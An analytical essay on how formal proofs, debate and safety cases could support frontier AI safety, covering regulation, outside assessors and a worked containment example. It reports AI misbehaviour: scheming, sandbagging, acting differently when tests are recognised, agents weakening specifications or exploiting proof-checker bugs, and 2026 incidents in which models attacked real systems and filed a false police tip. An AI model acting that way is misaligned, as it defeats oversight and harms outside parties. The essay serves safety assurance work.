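The theory shows how a weak judge can check a long piece of work. Suppose one debater claims that a calculation of about a million steps ends in a particular result, and must also state the intermediate result at the halfway point. The opponent picks the half it believes is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, which the judge can check. If the claim was false, an opponent who always picks a faulty half will win.

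Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both sides in a debate play perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who reads only one side's argument can settle problems in NP, those whose answers have short, easily checked proofs. Most computer scientists believe that NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

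However, perfect play may be far beyond any real model. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras reduced this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their version of debate, the honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more.

A dishonest debater can still try to split its case into so many small claims that neither side can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, addresses this by having one debater break up the problem and the other estimate how likely each part is to be true. The honest side then needs about as much computation as its opponent, provided small errors in these estimates do not change the overall answer too much. Experiments would have to show whether this condition holds for real research questions.

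The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked out how such theorems might fit into a safety case. In 2024, AISI observed that most frontier developers were not using formal proofs and that nobody knew whether the proofs would scale to frontier models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Its safety argument needs four claims.

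| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Training results, and evidence that it did not hold back |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | The theorems, and experiments with human judges |
| It stays about as honest in use | Continued training during deployment |
| The job can tolerate some errors | Analysis of what a few false answers could do |

The theorems bear mainly on the second claim, and even there they are not enough without empirical evidence. They describe the best strategy in a game, but training may not find that strategy. An agent might avoid trying certain behaviour during training so that training never changes it. The theorems also assume that the judge is reliable on the small final questions, but people can share a mistaken belief.

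If an assessor had 90% confidence in each of the four claims, assuming the earlier ones were true, confidence in the whole argument would be about 66%. Complete certainty about the second claim would raise this only to 73%. The sketch is most useful as a list of experiments still to be done. Its conclusion, that the agent is mostly honest, also could not justify giving the agent a job in which a single lie might be catastrophic.

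### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a more ambitious plan with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise of no harm.

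Suppose an AI system plans which power stations will run tomorrow. The world model would cover demand, the weather, line capacity and how often equipment fails. The specification might require the chance of a blackout to be below one in 100,000. A "gatekeeper" would reject any plan without a valid proof. Because the proof is about the plan, nobody has to understand the weights of the system that wrote it.

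*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 programme thesis, explains how certificates could make this practical. One kind of certificate is a barrier function, which gives every state of the system a number that is low where the system starts and high in every unsafe state. If no permitted step can raise the number past a threshold between those low and high values, the system can never become unsafe. Finding such a function may take an enormous search, which an AI system can do, but a small trusted program can check the function once it is found.

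Ammann directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. The programme has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could be useful in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

That aim has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to train specialised models and moved the money into proof tools. It also dropped the next phase of its work on physical systems such as supply chains. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to the programme's web page,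 *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on Android devices.

The programme will now test the idea mainly on software and hardware, where a world model is easiest to write. ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that the original plan was impossible.

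### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such guarantees are unlikely to protect against the most serious threats in the near future. Much like Fetzer in 1988, he starts from the idea that a proof is about symbols and not about the world. Proving that an AI system will not help create a dangerous virus, for example, would require a mathematical model of how molecules affect the human body, and biology has no complete set of rules from which to build one.

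Dickson adds that even with perfect rules, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of the world. He does not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon enough to help. A proof about a physical device also cannot be checked once and then trusted everywhere, because somebody has to keep inspecting the device to confirm it still matches its description.

Proponents of the proposal accept the first point in part, since they define the guarantee relative to a world model. They reply that the model does not have to reproduce the world in detail and can be deliberately pessimistic or allow for a range of probabilities. The collision avoidance proofs similarly allowed for a range of pilot responses. Ammann's thesis also includes monitors that compare new observations with the model and raise an alarm when the two don't match. She agrees with Dickson that a regulator needs good reason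 to believe that a proof concerns the system actually in use, and lists this among the unsolved problems.

These replies work well for a power grid, where engineers know the equipment and can measure it, but they are much weaker for a general-purpose assistant whose users may ask it about anything. Under a pessimistic model of what people might do with biological advice, the assistant probably could not answer most biology questions, while a permissive model would leave out the dangerous uses. The proposal therefore seems best suited to AI systems with a narrow task, which is also where earlier regulators gave proofs the most credit.

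### When AI agents write the proofs

The usual practical objection to formal proof has been the amount of work it takes. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters), Ammann puts the work on seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. The proofs now run to 1.3 million lines, according to seL4's *Fact Sheet*.

Mathematics shows how quickly this is changing. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math (2026) describes how agents directed by its staff did the same for the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof of the classification is about 15,000 pages long, and the project turned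 up mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

AI has begun to do similar work on software. Ammann describes a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, for which ordinary models had to write both the code and its proof. The models managed 82% of the tasks in the easiest proof language, but only 44% and 27% in the other two. Models have improved a lot since then. In 2026, a team at the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean, used a general-purpose AI to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. The result came with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

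If proofs took less work, evidence would be easier to keep up to date. At Darlington, people had to repair any proof that failed after a change. If agents can do the repairs, a developer who changes its sandbox every week could supply a new proof every week. Agents could also extend proofs to code that hasn't been proved, such as seL4's boot code and device drivers, where defects are more likely than in the proved parts.

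### What cheaper proofs leave unsolved

Software specifications are longer and easier to get wrong than Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and whose meaning mathematicians agree on. The zlib theorem is valuable, but it would also be true of a program that returned every file without compressing it. Nor does it by itself limit how much memory the program uses when an attacker sends a corrupt file. Someone has to notice that compression and memory use matter and include them in the specification.

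In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is right when the specification is fixed, but an agent that can edit the specification has the easier option of weakening it until the proof succeeds. For instance, it could add an assumption that the sandbox has no network connection, and then prove that no data can leave. The proof would be valid even if the real server were online. A regulator should therefore want different people, or at least a separate process, to control the specification, and should ask to see every assumption an agent added.

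A proof checker may also have an obscure bug that lets a false proof through. A human mathematician is unlikely to stumble on it, but thousands of AI agents searching for any proof the checker accepts might. Ammann therefore suggests verifying proof checkers themselves. Checking important results with two independently written programs, as Lawford and Wassyng proposed for reactors, would help too.

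She expects trust to come to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to read and understand. AI can help by looking for contradictions and surprising consequences in them. But it cannot prove how much risk the public should accept, and many assumptions can be checked only by measurement. An agent might prove in an afternoon that a sandbox blocks every unauthorised message, but engineers would still have to inspect the servers, measure the timing channels and find out which permissions the staff have actually given the agent.

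## Frontier AI safety cases: how a partial proof would be weighed

Unlike a nuclear reactor's protection system, a frontier AI model does not need a regulator's approval before release in Europe or the United States. Developers judge their own evidence, and the law mainly requires them to explain how they do it. Airbus asked a regulator for credit for its unit proofs, but a developer that has proved something about its sandbox has no regulator to ask. It can only include the proof in its own safety case and see whether reviewers find the case convincing.

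### Who judges the evidence now

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, a technology news site, it covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework showing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. In Europe, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

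OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's response to both. The risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These figures set a threshold for the size of a harm but no limit on its probability, so the framework has no counterpart to the failure probability of 10⁻³ that Sizewell B's safety analysis required of its computer. Instead, OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. In the top tier for cyber attacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

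OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier partly by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. A proof's assumptions would fit in this record.

The framework's rules for assessing and accepting risk do not mention formal proof. The examples of safety measures in the Code of Practice published in 2025 include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, but the Code does not specify how strong a guarantee must be or which other evidence it could replace. SB 53 leaves the level of acceptable risk to the developer's own framework.

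According to OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company that built the model therefore also decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

Federal oversight in the United States is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 centres on a voluntary 30-day review, according to the business website Digital Applied (2026). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls and leaves the country with self-regulation, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

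According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Because the auditors are due before the standards, the first audits may have little to measure a safety case against.

New laws could fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and backed four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. But creating assessors does not establish what evidence they should accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier OpenAI proposal on this point, because it specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail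 than how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or establish assessment bodies.

### Anthropic's proposal for a government agency

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models with cars, airplanes and drugs. He wrote that governments should block or reverse a model's release if it does not meet high safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that large developers test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

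A developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models, and publish a review of how rigorous the analysis is and whether the evaluator agrees with its conclusions. To discourage developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

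Anthropic's options for enforcement include letting an agency fine a developer, prohibit it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The agency could act if, for example, the risk assessment or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Under one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, and would only check that a competent outsider had examined the evidence.

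This differs from how the Canadian regulator chose part of the Darlington proofs and rechecked it. The Institute for Security and Technology calls Anthropic's proposal "FAA-style", but the proposal also lacks aviation's list of objectives that a proof may satisfy. Anthropic's proposed obligations for developers do not mention formal proof or define a "significant" risk. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluating frontier AI is a young discipline, which is a good reason not to fix a list of objectives yet.

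### Three arguments that a model is safe

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), much of the later work builds on a framework that Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in 2024. Most of these safety cases use one or more of three arguments.

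| Argument | Usual evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to do serious harm | Tests of dangerous skills, with experts helping the model to do its best | The testers may not have brought out its full ability |
| Safeguards would stop it | Attacks by specialist teams, tests of monitors and sandboxes | The model or an outside attacker may try something the testers did not |
| The model can be trusted not to try | Tests of its behaviour, training records, studies of its internal workings | It may behave differently when it recognises a test |

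Inability is the simplest argument, because a model that cannot write a working attack program needs no safeguard against doing so. But better prompts and tools can reveal skills that an earlier test missed, so OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower limit on what the model can do. A model may also underperform deliberately. The argument no longer holds once models improve enough, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes when this happened for OpenAI in cybersecurity. OpenAI's rules require safeguards for a model with critical capabilities during development as well as after release.

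The developer then has to show that the safeguards work. Suppose a specialist team makes 460 attempts to get harmful actions past a monitor, and the monitor catches every one. By the usual formula, this gives 99% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of such attempts. The calculation assumes that the team's attempts resemble the ones the monitor will face. This is a much bigger assumption than it was for the infusion pump, because an AI system might search for ways past the monitor that the team overlooked.

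An argument from trustworthiness has to show that the model would not misuse its abilities even if it could. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the safety evaluation company Apollo Research in which a training method reduced the measured rate of scheming (covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's) from over 10% to under 1%. The result is encouraging, but part of the reduction could come from models that had learned to recognise the tests.

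### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI showed models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. This undermines the basic assumption of statistical testing, that a system faces the same kind of demands in tests as in service.

Suppose a model would misbehave once in 1,000 tasks of a certain kind in real use, but never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Of 10,000 tests, only 1,000 then provide any information. The chance of a clean record is

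0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the model never recognised a test, it would have about a one in 22,000 chance of passing all 10,000. Passing them all would be strong evidence about an ordinary program, but it is weak evidence about this model because the model may recognise tests.

If a model recognises a fraction r of the tests, a tester needs n/(1 − r) tests to learn as much as from n unrecognised ones. If r is 0.9, supporting a failure probability of 10⁻³ takes 46,000 tests instead of the usual 4,600. If the model recognises every test, no number is enough. Nobody knows r for certain, because a model may recognise a test even when its output doesn't mention it. The tests it recognises may also be the most important ones, because an obvious opportunity to escape oversight rarely comes up in ordinary work.

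More realistic tests lower r, as do records of what models do in real use. A proof about a sandbox avoids the problem altogether, because it covers anything a program inside the sandbox might do, whether or not the model that wrote the program detected the test. Such a proof supports the argument from safeguards. The argument from trustworthiness has much less support from proofs, mainly the theorems about debate.

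### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing. eWeek reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, and began rewriting its safety rules. On 28 September the company published initial guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which call for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind continues.

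Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail. The documentation has to cover training that discourages bad behaviour, sandboxing, live monitoring, and whether models recognise tests and adapt to them.

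Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent. The team in charge of the training run must respond. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the case. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

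The written dissent is a good idea because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour. A dissenter could ask whether a proof covers the sandbox that OpenAI actually uses, which a proof tool cannot determine. The pause rule is also valuable because a safety case can stop being true. Both depend on OpenAI employees, although the company holds senior leaders accountable for safety in their performance reviews.

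McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that nobody can check a company's answer to that question unless it includes a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI's guidelines identify who can stop a run, but the account of them gives no number for the risk a reviewer may accept. Two reviewers could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to proceed.

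On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's practice for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These are claims about networks and software, so a proof could support them much more directly than it could support a claim about a model's intentions.

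### Outside assessors

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors in September. The principles include time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

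Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims depend on one another. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence if monitors could not have noticed an attempt, so doubt about the last claim also weakens the third.

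Transluce has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is partly a check on the test oracle, which in other industries has often received less attention than the number of tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access, which makes it harder for OpenAI to prepare only the parts it expects METR to examine. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work.

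The assessors face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo is allowed to explain how these limits affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but considers it a retreat from the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised earlier. Safety researchers make the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

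A proof could reduce the need to trust such reports, because outsiders can rerun a machine-checked proof if the developer publishes it. But they could not confirm that the developer's servers match the proof, so an assessor with access would still have to inspect the servers.

### Do AI safety cases borrow only the form?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI safety cases have adopted the name and notation of older safety cases but not their method. In other industries, a safety case runs from the start of development until the system is retired. Engineers identify hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Most published AI cases focus on whether to release a finished model.

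The resulting argument is that a model is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with how engineers judge aircraft engines. Engineers test engines, for instance against bird strikes, but they consider an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. The researchers also criticise a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyber attack, but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough.

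A partial proof could easily lead to the same mistake. If a developer places "formally verified kernel" directly under the claim "the model cannot escape", the reader has to guess at the steps between, including those that involve the permissions, the network equipment and the unproved code.

They also point out that established industries take the safety requirements in each component's specification from standards and hazard analysis, but frontier AI has few agreed standards to draw on. A developer can prove that its sandbox blocks every connection not on an approved list, but somebody first has to work out which connections are dangerous.

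Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with the complexity of general-purpose neural networks. This is reasonable for a model's weights, but it does not apply to the ordinary software around them. In their own proposal's example about weapons knowledge, they add two training methods in turn to reduce the remaining risk, but do not estimate how much either one reduces it. Their main complaint, that safety cases come too late, is less true of OpenAI's September guidelines, which apply before and during training.

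Westover (2026) is more pessimistic in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under commercial pressure, and dangerous work would continue with their approval. This objection is serious for cases that rest on a model's good intentions, but less so for a narrow claim about containment, because engineers already know a lot about isolating computers. However, containing a model during tests does not show that it would be safe to release.

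### A worked example: no route to the internet

Suppose a developer wants to use a closed network of practice machines to test how well a coding agent finds security flaws. In its safety case, the developer claims that during the tests, no program the agent runs can exchange data with a computer outside that network.

The developer first has to draw a system boundary, a step that Long (2026) describes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. The boundary separates the parts the developer is responsible for from the environment. If it contains only the sandbox, the safety case will miss a practice machine with a second network connection. Here the boundary should include the sandbox, the practice machines, the network equipment, the services that store results, and the staff who set everything up.

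The sandbox runs on a kernel with a proof, like seL4's, that it enforces its permissions on every program. The developer would have to repeat tests of behaviour for each new model but can reuse the proof. The rest of the claim needs other evidence, and each piece has to address a particular gap, as the nuclear regulators require of compensating evidence.

| What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|
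| The kernel enforces the permissions | Formal proof for the exact version and processor in use |
| The permissions allow no route out of the practice network | Automatic comparison with an approved list at every launch, and a second engineer's review of the list |
| The practice machines and network equipment have no outside connection | Inspection, and a harmless connection attempt from every machine before the agent starts |
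| Boot code, drivers and management software do not open a route | Security tests, and limits on what this code can access |
| Services that store results do not pass data on | Review of their settings and permissions |
| If a route opens anyway, somebody notices and stops the run | A separate monitor on the outgoing link, and rehearsed stops |

Configuration deserves the most attention. Suppose one launch in 1,000 has a wrong setting that leaves a route open. Over 1,000 launches, the chance of at least one open route is

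1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Complete certainty about the kernel would not change this figure. If an automatic check catches 99% of the wrong settings, the chance falls to about 1%. But the check must not depend on the same mistake. If an engineer accidentally adds an outside address to the approved list, a tool that compares the settings with that list will find nothing wrong. The connection attempts before each launch are useful because they do not rely on the list.

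Monitoring cannot replace any of this, because it limits how long a connection lasts but does not prevent one. It therefore supports a weaker claim, that any connection would be short. A gigabit-per-second link could still transfer about 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds, and more during the time needed to notice the problem.

### How the assumption failed in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

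A proof of the kernel would have remained valid throughout such an incident. The false assumption was that the test network was closed.

In these incidents, the models attacked real systems while wrongly believing that they were in a test. Developers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will behave well because it believes it is being tested. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

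In a safety case, containment and the model's restraint are therefore not independent safeguards. A developer might estimate a one-in-1,000 chance of an open connection and a one-in-100 chance that the model would attack a real system, then multiply them to get one in 100,000. But if the model's instructions describe a simulation, an open connection also makes those instructions false. The chance of an attack could then be close to one, and the combined figure close to one in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby's term for a cause common to both channels covers this possibility.

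A specification can also fail when internet access is intentional, as a different incident shows. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model submitted a false tip about a killing to the Philadelphia police, which a spam filter caught. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting a form. Suppose Anthropic had routed the model's actions through a gateway proven to enforce every one of these rules. If the gateway, like the model, had not classed the tip as destructive, it would have let the form through, and the proof would still have been correct.

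### What would void the case

A developer should decide before the tests begin which events would invalidate its safety case. Otherwise, the people who want the run to continue will have to decide under pressure.

| Event | What it undermines | What has to happen before tests resume |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers update the kernel or change the processor | The proof, which may now concern a different system | Rerun or extend the proof |
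| Somebody changes a permission or gives the agent a new tool | The approved list | Review the new list and repeat the launch checks |
| Researchers find a flaw in a driver or the boot code | The claim about unproved code | Repair the flaw, repeat the security tests and search earlier logs |
| The monitor fails, or nobody answers an alert | The claim that somebody would stop the run | Restore the monitor and rehearse a stop |
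| Any data reaches an outside computer | The main claim | Stop every run with the same set-up until engineers find the cause |

A more capable model should also prompt a review, even though the kernel proof still applies. In security tests, the drivers and management software withstood attacks by the earlier model and the developer's own specialists, but a better model might find flaws that both missed.

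An assessor could reasonably accept the proof in place of repeated attacks on the kernel's memory protection, for the proved version and properties, and let the developer reuse it after training a new model. The proof should not count as evidence for the launch check, the network inspection or the rehearsed stops, because it doesn't cover them. The developer would do better to use the time saved to improve the launch check. With the figures above, raising the share of wrong settings it catches from 99% to 99.9% would cut the chance of an open route over 1,000 launches from about 1% to about 0.1%.
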